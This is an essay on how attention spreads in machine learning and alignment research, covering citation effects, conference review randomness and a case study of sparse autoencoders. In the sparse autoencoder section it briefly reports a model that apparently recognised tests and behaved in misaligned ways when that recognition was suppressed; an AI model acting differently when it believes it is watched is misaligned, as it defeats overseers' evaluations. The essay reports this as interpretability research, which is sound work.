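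Haque and Ginsparg also describe an older natural experiment. Phillips and colleagues found in 1991 that medical research received more citations after a newspaper covered it. During a strike, the newspaper kept an archive of the stories it would have published. The research in those stories got no comparable boost, so the extra citations seem to have come from the coverage itself and not just from journalists choosing important research.

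### Does a tweet bring citations?

Social media made it possible to test the effect of visibility in randomised experiments, where the largest differences appear in downloads. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by eleven life scientists who had an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers at the start. Each scientist chose a journal. Ten times, the coordinator randomly picked five recent articles from that journal, and the scientist tweeted about one of them in their usual style without telling followers about the experiment. This gave 110 tweeted articles and 440 for comparison.

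In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day. After three years, the tweeted articles averaged 8.6 citations in the Web of Science database, compared with 8.0 for the others, and 13.4 in Google Scholar, compared with 12.0. Neither increase was statistically significant. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 770 tweeted articles to detect the 7% increase in Web of Science and 330 to detect the 12% increase in Google Scholar. The experiment therefore makes a doubling of citations very unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest gain.

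Two other trials also found no significant effect. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports that 89 articles promoted with one post from a journal's account averaged 5.35 citations after two years, while 88 others averaged 7.09. But the post didn't increase visits or downloads either, so it apparently didn't make the articles more visible, and the trial is weak evidence about the effect of visibility on citations. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial with 162 articles, promotion raised the median score for online attention from 1 to 4, but both groups had a median of one citation after about a year, which is a short time for citations to build up.

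Branch and colleagues also review earlier trials with more positive results. One randomised 694 cardiology articles and found that those tweeted received 12% more citations. However, the tweets came with a day of free access to the articles, and an outside analyst argued that the result was not significant after allowing for how much citation counts vary. Another trial promoted 24 headache papers with press releases, graphics and posts on several platforms. Their citations rose by 11% to 19%, depending on the database.

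Audience is a likely reason why a place on a list brings citations when a tweet brings few or none, because extra readers matter for citations only if they are potential authors. Each tweet by Branch and colleagues led to 18 clicks on average, and accounts of that size typically have as many followers from the general public as from science. In astrophysics, an accidental first place on a list brought roughly 40 additional downloads, mostly from people who follow new astrophysics papers and may soon write one themselves.

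Machine learning researchers use Twitter more than most researchers do, so tweets might increase citations more in their field. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two people, known as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly share new machine learning preprints with large audiences. They matched each shared paper with an unshared one on a similar topic, from the same year and the same conference or journal, with similarly prominent authors. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

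The papers were not shared at random, and the two people who shared them may be good at spotting work that will become popular anyway. Where review scores were available, shared and unshared papers had similar scores. Weissburg and colleagues also used the scores to estimate how much of the difference in citations came from unmeasured qualities. Before this adjustment, sharing was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of being in the more cited half of papers and a 9-percentage-point higher chance of being in the top tenth. The adjustment reduced these estimates, but they remained above zero.

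This method assumes that any hidden quality that attracts citations affects reviewers' scores to the same degree. That is doubtful for qualities such as timeliness or a catchy result. A reviewer may give two papers the same score even when AK can easily tell which one people will talk about. So the true effect of sharing is probably smaller than the gap between the medians, and possibly much smaller.

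### Famous authors and lucky applicants

A prize can change an author's reputation without changing the papers they have already written. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) used this to test whether reputation affects citations. They studied scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious funder of biomedical research, and compared citations to their earlier papers with citations to closely matched papers by other scientists. The appointed scientists' earlier papers gained citations after the appointment, but the gain was small and short-lived. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the scientist had been less prominent before the appointment.

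People seem to rely on others' judgment most when they can't judge for themselves, as with the trivia questions, so status could matter more in alignment than in biomedicine.

Advantages in funding seem to be larger and last longer. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch applicants whose review scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, which helps separate the effect of a first grant from the ability of its winners. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it.

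The winners' later success didn't seem to come from what they achieved with the first grant. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards. A near miss can therefore lead someone to stop applying, even if later judges would have treated them fairly. A similar rejection could lead a researcher on an unfashionable alignment agenda to switch topics, and an observer would see only that fewer people were working on that agenda.

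### What is known about safety papers

For AI safety, most of the evidence is correlational. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models or methods. They covered three weaknesses of language models: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and hallucination. Only 39% of the benchmarks' code repositories ran without modification.

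Chu and colleagues use citation density to measure the adoption of benchmarks. It tended to be higher for benchmarks with prominent authors and for those with code that ran immediately. Automated scores of code quality had no clear relationship with adoption, and prominent authors didn't write noticeably better code.

This looks like a Matthew effect, but there are other explanations. Clean code is only a small part of what makes a safety benchmark good, and prominent authors may have written better test questions. Researchers also have a practical reason to use the same benchmark as others, which is that they can compare results. The finding about code that runs suggests that practical merit matters, since working code saves the next researcher days of work. With only 31 benchmarks, these influences would be hard to separate even with a good measure of quality.

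Unequal citation counts can't by themselves show how much feedback contributes to the inequality. In the neighbouring field of bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers and found a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. It mentions the Matthew effect as something that can reinforce such concentration, but doesn't test it. In the worked example above, where all papers are equally good, the expected number of citations is about 8 for the paper of median age, and the mean is 20. Some of the skew in the bias papers must come from age, since they span more than a decade, and some probably comes from quality.

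Who works with whom may determine how far feedback spreads. Roytburg and Miller built a network of co-authors from 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics (mainly research on fairness, accountability and present harms). They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the groups. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 89.7%.

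If researchers mostly hear about papers from their co-authors, a paper's early lead in one group might have little effect in the other. This division could also strengthen the first-mover advantage. In Newman's data, early papers had a lasting lead when their topic formed a separate field, but not when it was part of a larger one. The first papers on a safety topic would therefore benefit more if safety researchers mainly cited each other than if they cited work from across machine learning.

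The co-authorship data can't show which is the case, because people can read and cite researchers they never collaborate with. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because citations are a noisier sign of intellectual engagement. The division may also be less sharp than 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as "mixed", although a single paper with keywords from both fields was enough for that label.

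None of these studies tests whether a safety paper gains citations because it already has some. They also leave out the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where a post can influence people without being formally cited. Haque and Ginsparg's method would be the easiest to apply to safety papers on arXiv. A researcher with the submission times and daily lists could compare safety papers that landed at the top or bottom of a list by accident with those in the middle, without judging any paper's quality.

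## Does machine learning research go through fads?

A topic is a fad only if attention to it rose or fell by more than the evidence warranted, so a steep rise alone does not make it one. Suppose a new method halves the error rate on a hard problem, other groups confirm the result within months, and the number of papers about the method grows tenfold. Researchers could have reacted this way without seeing one another's choices. The topic would be a fad if the number of papers grew that much while attempts to repeat the result kept failing.

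Testing whether machine learning research goes through fads requires measuring evidence as well as attention. Studies of research trends count papers and citations, which measure attention, but they seldom measure evidence.

### Topics that surge

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used keywords to sort 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. It argues that major topics stay marginal for years and then surge at several conferences within one to three years. The number of papers with a keyword containing "language model" stayed below 340 a year through 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

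Khanbayov and Kurban contrast these surges with the steady growth of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning grew from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew from 2,445 papers to 19,800, so its share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Attention did shift toward language models, which went from under 4% of papers in 2022 to 19% in 2025.

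Neither surge looks like a fad, because both followed advances that anyone could check by using the models. Some declines also have explanations other than fashion. Papers on neural radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes, peaked at one conference in 2023, just before a newer technique became popular. Other declines are partly changes of name. "Pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 at the main conference on computational linguistics, and researchers then switched to "large language models". Borges and Cajueiro (2023), in *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, found an earlier shift from "neural networks" to deep learning, which also uses neural networks.

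Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict surges. They counted a topic as having surged if its best year between 2023 and 2025 had at least three times as many papers as 2022. Because the conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, a topic that tripled by 2025 increased its share of papers by only about a third.

Their early-warning signature has four criteria. The topic must have first reached three papers a year within the previous three years, and its count must have grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years. It must also have appeared at three or more of the five conferences and have between 5 and 300 papers a year. They applied these criteria to the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022:

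| Topics in 2022 | Surged by 2025 | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Met all four criteria | 19 | 52 |
| Did not meet all four | 11 | 141 |

Of the topics that met the criteria, 27% surged, compared with 7% of the others and 13.5% overall. Of the 30 topics that surged, 19 met the criteria. Interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, didn't meet them because it was too old to count as new.

The signature may do worse on future topics. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they drew the criteria from five known successes, including language models and others that surged after 2022. They concede that they tuned the criteria on those cases.

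Even a perfect forecast would not identify fads, because recent growth would predict further growth whether researchers were copying one another or needed several years to work out the consequences of a real advance. The 52 topics that failed to surge were not necessarily fads either. The count for one of them, federated learning (training a model on many devices without pooling their data), peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level, so the topic grew faster than the conferences did.

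Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that researchers could use similar criteria to choose a topic. Three of their four conditions concern how recently and how widely other people have taken up the topic, and the fourth is that it has a clear trail of foundational papers. Someone who followed this rule without judging those papers would be herding, and if enough people did the same, they would produce the surges that the rule predicts.

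Fast growth may even be a reason for some caution. *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution* (Yun, Kim and Jeong, 2015) analysed English texts from 1800 to 2008. In its model, scientific concepts that became common slowly tended to have more innate strength than those that became common quickly. However, this "strength" is a quantity in a model of word use and doesn't measure whether the science was right.

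### The BERT wave

In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that other researchers could download and adapt. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted papers on BERT and two of its variants at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They included papers that studied or modified one of these models and excluded those that only compared it with something else. The number of papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference. NeurIPS grew by 63% over those two years, so their share rose by more than 80%.

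Besiroglu and colleagues explain why academics would want to join in, though they did not divide these papers between universities and companies. Academic labs produced about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and only about 10% in the early 2020s. Training even a medium-sized BERT could cost too much for an academic project. Researchers who downloaded one got a tested model without paying to train it or needing engineers to run a large computing cluster.

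Companies also gain from giving models away. Outsiders find bugs and suggest improvements, and new employees already know the company's tools. Once many papers use the same model, it becomes a standard for comparison, which gives other researchers another reason to use it. Besiroglu and colleagues note that such standards can prevent competing ones from emerging.

The rise of BERT doesn't meet the test for a fad, since BERT gave researchers something useful to study that they could not have built themselves. But if Google had kept it private and another company had released a different model, many of the same people would probably have studied that one instead. Attention can therefore depend on what is available as well as on what is best, even if researchers don't copy each other. Alignment researchers who need to see a model's internal activity face the same constraint, because they can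 only study models whose developers give them access.

### The same papers and the same datasets

New topics can surge while researchers keep citing the same old papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, of which AI was one of the ten largest. They compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

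| Papers published in the field that year | Correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next | Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

The correlation is 1 if the 50 most cited papers keep the same order. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. In electrical engineering, the most cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

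Chu and Evans propose two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors cite famous papers to show where their work belongs. New ideas also compete for attention, and when too many arrive at once, none has time to spread through the field. In small fields, papers that reached the most cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, the few that reached it typically did so in under a year, too fast for the gradual build-up that preferential attachment would produce.

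A field might instead grow because its early papers were fruitful, in which case researchers would be right to keep citing them. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that they can't rule this out directly. After they controlled for time and for lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, much less than the gap of 0.49 in the table. But field size still mattered, since in electrical engineering the same authors cited the most famous papers more often when the field was larger.

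A later study of machine learning, Fan Huang's *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), found little sign of the decline in disruptive work. It examined submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. A paper scored as more disruptive the further later work had moved from the work that paper built on. The yearly average stayed between 0.75 and 0.82, which Huang calls essentially flat, although it was highest in the first year and lowest in 2024. The study used a different measure from Chu and Evans and counted only citations between ICLR submissions, so it does not refute them.

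Researchers may also rely on too few datasets. *LAND* (2026) studied datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way brains process information. Over ten years, researchers cited about 14 datasets for every new one released, which suggests healthy reuse. But the median paper cited only one dataset, though not necessarily the same one as other papers, so readers could not tell from a typical paper whether its method would work on others.

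*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets, describes how models can exploit accidental patterns in a dataset to do well without learning the intended task. For example, if every photograph of a cow in a dataset has grass in it, a model can score well by detecting grass. A hundred papers that report progress on that dataset would all share this flaw, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers might then follow a fad without knowing it, because more attention to the dataset produces more results that seem to justify the attention. Safety researchers run the same risk when they compare methods on one popular benchmark.

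### Two committees, the same papers

Acceptance at a major conference is an early signal of a paper's worth, and two experiments at NeurIPS measured how much acceptance depends on luck. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first in 2014, when they chaired the conference, by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. They revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, when NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014.

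| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but another set of reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers. But many disagreements were over borderline papers. Each committee's area chair, who recommended its decision, noted whether it was a close call. Counting disagreements that involve a close call as agreements lowers the rate to 16%.

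Committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. In 26 of these 54 cases, one committee highlighted a paper that the other rejected. The emergent misalignment paper received such labels at another conference, and they may be weak evidence of exceptional quality.

The field's growth does not seem to have made reviewing much more random. In *The Review Lottery*, Feilian Huang (2026) estimated from public scores that two ICLR committees would disagree 20–25% of the time, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

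Review scores still contain some information about later citations. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the two among accepted papers, but found one among rejected papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected. Those with the highest average scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. Acceptance at ICLR can't explain this difference, since all of these papers were rejected.

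*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.56 between review scores and citations for ICLR 2025. Among 126 papers, the ten with the highest scores included five of the 13 most cited, compared with one expected by chance. Some of this relationship could reflect the attention that accepted papers receive. Fan Huang found practically no correlation between scores and disruptiveness, so reviewers seem unable to predict which papers will change a field's direction.

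Luck matters most near the cut-off, but even there acceptance depends partly on a paper's scores. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined ICLR papers whose average scores were within half a standard deviation of the score that gave a 50% chance of acceptance. The chance of acceptance ranged from about 12% at the bottom of this band to 86% at the top.

### From a lucky acceptance to a popular topic

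An accepted paper gets a place in the programme, an audience and a line on its authors' CVs. If these bring citations and new collaborators, one of two equally good papers can end up with many more of both because it had different reviewers. Chance can also favour one topic over another. Suppose researchers submit ten equally good papers on each of two new topics, and each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance. About one time in nine, the conference will accept at least four papers on one topic and at most one on the other. Newcomers who saw only the programme could easily conclude that the first topic was more promising.

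With a hundred papers on each topic, such a lopsided result would almost never occur. Chance in reviewing should therefore matter more for small agendas such as AI control than for interpretability. Silva and Oduro found only two conference papers on AI control in six years. Chance in reviewing matters less for agendas that spread mainly through forums.

It is unclear how much acceptance at a conference itself increases a paper's citations. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matched language-processing papers by content and found that those at general machine learning conferences received about 75% more citations than those at specialist ones. This may be because authors who publish at the general conferences have more followers. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) suggests that prestigious conferences make papers more visible and credible, but notes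 that nobody can run a trial that accepts papers at random.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment was close to such a trial. The organisers chose papers at random for a second review and accepted any paper that either committee liked, unless it had a fatal flaw. This raised a paper's chance of acceptance from about 23% to 34%. Comparing the later citations of all these papers with those of all other submissions would give an estimate of how much acceptance adds to citations. The estimate would be rough because only about 11 in every 100 of the chosen papers owed their acceptance to the second review.

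### Hardware, tools, data and money

Researchers may also move to a topic together because the same change made it worthwhile for all of them. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the computation used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, while chip capacity typically doubles every two years. Over four years, computation would grow 256-fold and chip capacity fourfold. Better chips therefore explain only part of the growth, and much of the rest came from companies that could afford far larger training runs.

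New methods also let researchers train models on huge collections of text and images that nobody had labelled by hand. These methods and free models such as BERT opened up questions that few groups could have studied before. A change like this can be enough to explain a surge in research that begins soon after it, although researchers copying each other could still make the surge larger.

Commercial demand affects some areas more than others. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that industry most strongly influenced research into web search and information retrieval. Language research increasingly depended on large collaborations led by companies. Customer demand is some evidence that a method works, so following it isn't necessarily a fad. But it is poor evidence about safety,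 since customers may be satisfied with a system whose rare failures they have never seen.

All of these explanations could apply to mechanistic interpretability. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, it grew from 13 papers in 2023 to 100 in 2025, and its share of papers at the five conferences nearly quintupled. They attribute this to the growing need to understand large language models. That is plausible, but the need doesn't show that the popular methods meet it, and neither do paper counts. Finding out requires checking a method's results against simpler alternatives, as researchers later did with sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into readable parts.

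## Was the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders a case of herding?

Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rose steeply in 2023 and 2024 and then fell. Researchers have also compared SAEs with simpler methods, so SAE research is one of the few alignment agendas with a record of both how much attention it received and how well its methods performed.

A language model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent more concepts than they have numbers. Each concept gets its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

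An SAE tries to separate the directions again. It approximates the activations x as a weighted sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the directions d₁ to dₘ form a dictionary, typically 16 to 64 times as large as the list of numbers, and almost all the weights z are zero for any given word. Training makes the approximation more accurate while penalising the use of many weights. Researchers then collect the texts in which a direction has a large weight and label the direction, usually by asking another language model what the texts have in common.

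Sparse autoencoders appealed to alignment researchers because nobody had to know in advance which concepts to look for. With a complete and accurate dictionary of a model's concepts, an overseer might notice that the model was planning to deceive someone even if its answers gave no sign of it.

### How interest grew

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) date from at least 2011, but two teams, one at Anthropic, applied them to small language models in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) credits those teams with finding directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others. In May 2024 Anthropic reported that SAEs also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. By amplifying a single direction, it produced a version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 that summer. In August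 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Training those SAEs took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

Doubts appeared early. *EIS XIII* (2024) checked its author's earlier predictions against Anthropic's May paper. The paper's score was the number of listed achievements it delivered minus the sum of the probabilities the author had given them. It came to −0.74, a mild disappointment. The larger complaint was that Anthropic had presented hand-picked demonstrations and had not shown that SAEs were competitive for finding and fixing faults in a model.

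According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs had been the hot topic of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half by early 2025, but few studies had rigorously compared them with standard methods. Most instead measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed the language model's activations, or how well the model still predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

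### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the broadest comparison. It used two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from the labels of Gemma Scope's own directions. One task was to detect whether a text contained a concept, and the other was to steer the model into including the concept in its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

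| Method | Detection (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of averages is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. The last two rows suggest that the SAEs detected concepts poorly largely because of labelling, since the same SAEs did far better when labelled examples helped to choose the direction. Wu and colleagues concede that shallow automatic labels were partly to blame. Even with labelled examples, the SAEs only matched a word-counting method at detection, and their steering did not improve.

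A study of probing reached a similar conclusion. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published their own negative results on SAEs. They wanted a detector for harmful requests that would still work on unfamiliar data, including new jailbreaks. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction separating labelled examples. The team expected a probe built from a few SAE directions to do better on such data because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

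The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data, where 1 is perfect. A single SAE direction could not fit the training data. About 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted they would do better. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar data, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

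The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless examples included questions. A probe could therefore have relied on question marks instead of detecting harmful content. The team corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. They wrote that their own results alone would not have justified the change, but that other groups had also gotten poor results in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

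In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, announcing that the team would shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems, starting with the simplest method. In one of its examples, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the model behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

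### Replies and work since

Defenders answered that the comparisons had used the wrong directions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguished directions that respond to a concept in the input from those that affect the output, and found that the second kind steer much better. Jørgensen and Hansen replied directly to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They labelled SAE directions using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each subject. With these, SAEs steered about as well as light retraining on several subjects, although prompting remained better.

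This is a real improvement, but the comparison favours SAEs. Light retraining was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while the SAEs were scored on steering towards concepts that the new procedure had selected. Those concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The procedure also needs labelled data, and part of the original appeal of SAEs was that they did not.

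Other results weakened the case for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so that they could check whether SAEs recovered them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. The team then trained SAEs on real models with part of each SAE fixed at random values or kept close to them. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 in a probing test, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that SAEs often get similar interpretability scores on trained and untrained language models.

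Such scores had helped persuade people that SAEs worked. If a partly random SAE can score nearly as well as a trained one, the scores are weak evidence that the trained one has found the model's real concepts.

Research has still continued. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey with a cut-off of 12 October 2026, found 194 candidate studies, mainly from 2024 onwards, and reviewed 138. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) again finds that common ways of choosing directions are not the best for steering. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained with a tenth of the usual data did almost as well on a probing test (0.797 versus 0.805), but warns that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites applications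 to models of single cells and of brain recordings. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) appeared in November.

By late 2026, SAEs were an active research topic and a useful tool for exploration, but researchers no longer assumed they would lead to an understanding of a whole model. Publications can't show how much the leading laboratories use them internally.

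### Did attention outrun the evidence?

In 2024, researchers had good evidence that SAEs found many directions people could interpret and that the method worked on large models, but little evidence that these directions helped anyone do something useful that a simpler method could not.

A field can reasonably invest before it has such evidence. Suppose SAEs had a 10% chance of transforming interpretability, worth 100 units, and would otherwise be a modest tool worth 5. Their expected value would be

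0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

That could justify many projects even though the most likely outcome was a modest tool. But it would also justify testing early whether the large benefit was realistic, and the field was slow to do this. Google DeepMind says its team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and learned little about the main question in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. The team had been improving reconstruction scores without knowing what score would make an SAE useful.

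The growth in sparse autoencoder research in 2024 therefore looks at least partly like a fad. It is unclear how large the excess was, because there is no agreed number of researchers who should work on a promising but untested method.

The fall in enthusiasm is easier to justify. If the tests of 2025 cut the chance of a transformation from 10% to 2%, the expected value in the example would drop from 14.5 to 6.9. Researchers would then have good reason to withdraw about half their effort, even though SAEs were as useful as before. Smith and colleagues took a similar position: they still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and thought research on the limitations of SAEs was valuable.

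In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga describes being told that SAEs don't work and calls this an overcorrection. agarriga argues that many directions are interpretable, that researchers can trace a model's computations while keeping track of what the SAE fails to explain, and that better engineering could reduce the errors. agarriga also considers SAEs the best attempt so far at decomposing a model's concepts. That is a reason to keep some people working on SAEs, but not necessarily as many as in 2024.

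If the disappointment with sparse autoencoders was excessive, it seems to have affected conversation more than research output, given how many studies the 2026 survey found. But research takes time to publish, so some of those studies may have begun before the mood changed.

### Easy experiments, mentors and money

Even without herding, a topic can get more attention than the evidence justifies, because researchers may have other reasons to choose it. SAEs, for example, offered quick feedback. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE and could then score it on standard benchmarks. A student could try a new design one day and know the next whether the scores had improved. Few problems in agent foundations offer such quick feedback.

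Free tools further reduced the work needed to study SAEs, much as BERT had done for language research. With Gemma Scope, people could study SAEs without training any. Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had SAEs so that they would have less training to do, and Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma Scope as well. Critics and defenders therefore concentrated on the same family of models for a practical reason unrelated to their opinions of SAEs.

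Mentors mattered too. agarriga attributes much of the surge to the charisma of Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, and to the number of enthusiastic young people Nanda was mentoring. A mentor can make a topic look more widely endorsed than it is. If one mentor chooses SAEs and assigns them to 20 students, an outsider sees 21 researchers on the topic, but only the mentor may have judged it independently. The students may still be acting sensibly, since beginners learn more from a project their supervisor understands.

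Jobs and funding are harder to assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all training SAEs in 2024, so experience with them was presumably useful to anyone who wanted to work there. Dan Hendrycks thinks Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers drove the wider interest, but this is hard to test for SAEs because nobody seems to have published figures on SAE grants or vacancies. A small complication for the funding explanation is that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, partly funded AxBench, which did much to damage the reputation of SAEs.

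The timing of the fall is some evidence about people's motives. In a simple information cascade, a credible negative result from anyone should be enough to make doubters leave. AxBench appeared two months before Google DeepMind's post, yet agarriga puts the turning point at the post. That is consistent with people following a large laboratory's priorities, either because they trust its judgement or because they want to work there. But it is also consistent with people responding to accumulating evidence, since the post added a new experiment and brought together several earlier results. Two months is also a short time to abandon a project.

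### Looking where the light is good

Some alignment theorists call most empirical work on current models "streetlight" research, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. They argue that researchers choose questions that give clear, fundable results and postpone the ones safety depends on, such as how to recognise a concept no human has ever had. Researchers may reply that simpler work will prepare them for those questions, but the theorists want to distinguish what a project addresses now from what it might address later.

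The enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders did resemble herding in one respect. Researchers worked on reducing reconstruction error because it was easy to measure, but it turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness.

Empirical researchers reply that hard questions become possible to work on only when someone builds the tools for them. They also expect useful discoveries to come from trying simple things and following up surprises, and they think nobody can plan these discoveries by reasoning about the hardest problem in advance. And in a small field, a question may be neglected just because nobody has had time for it.

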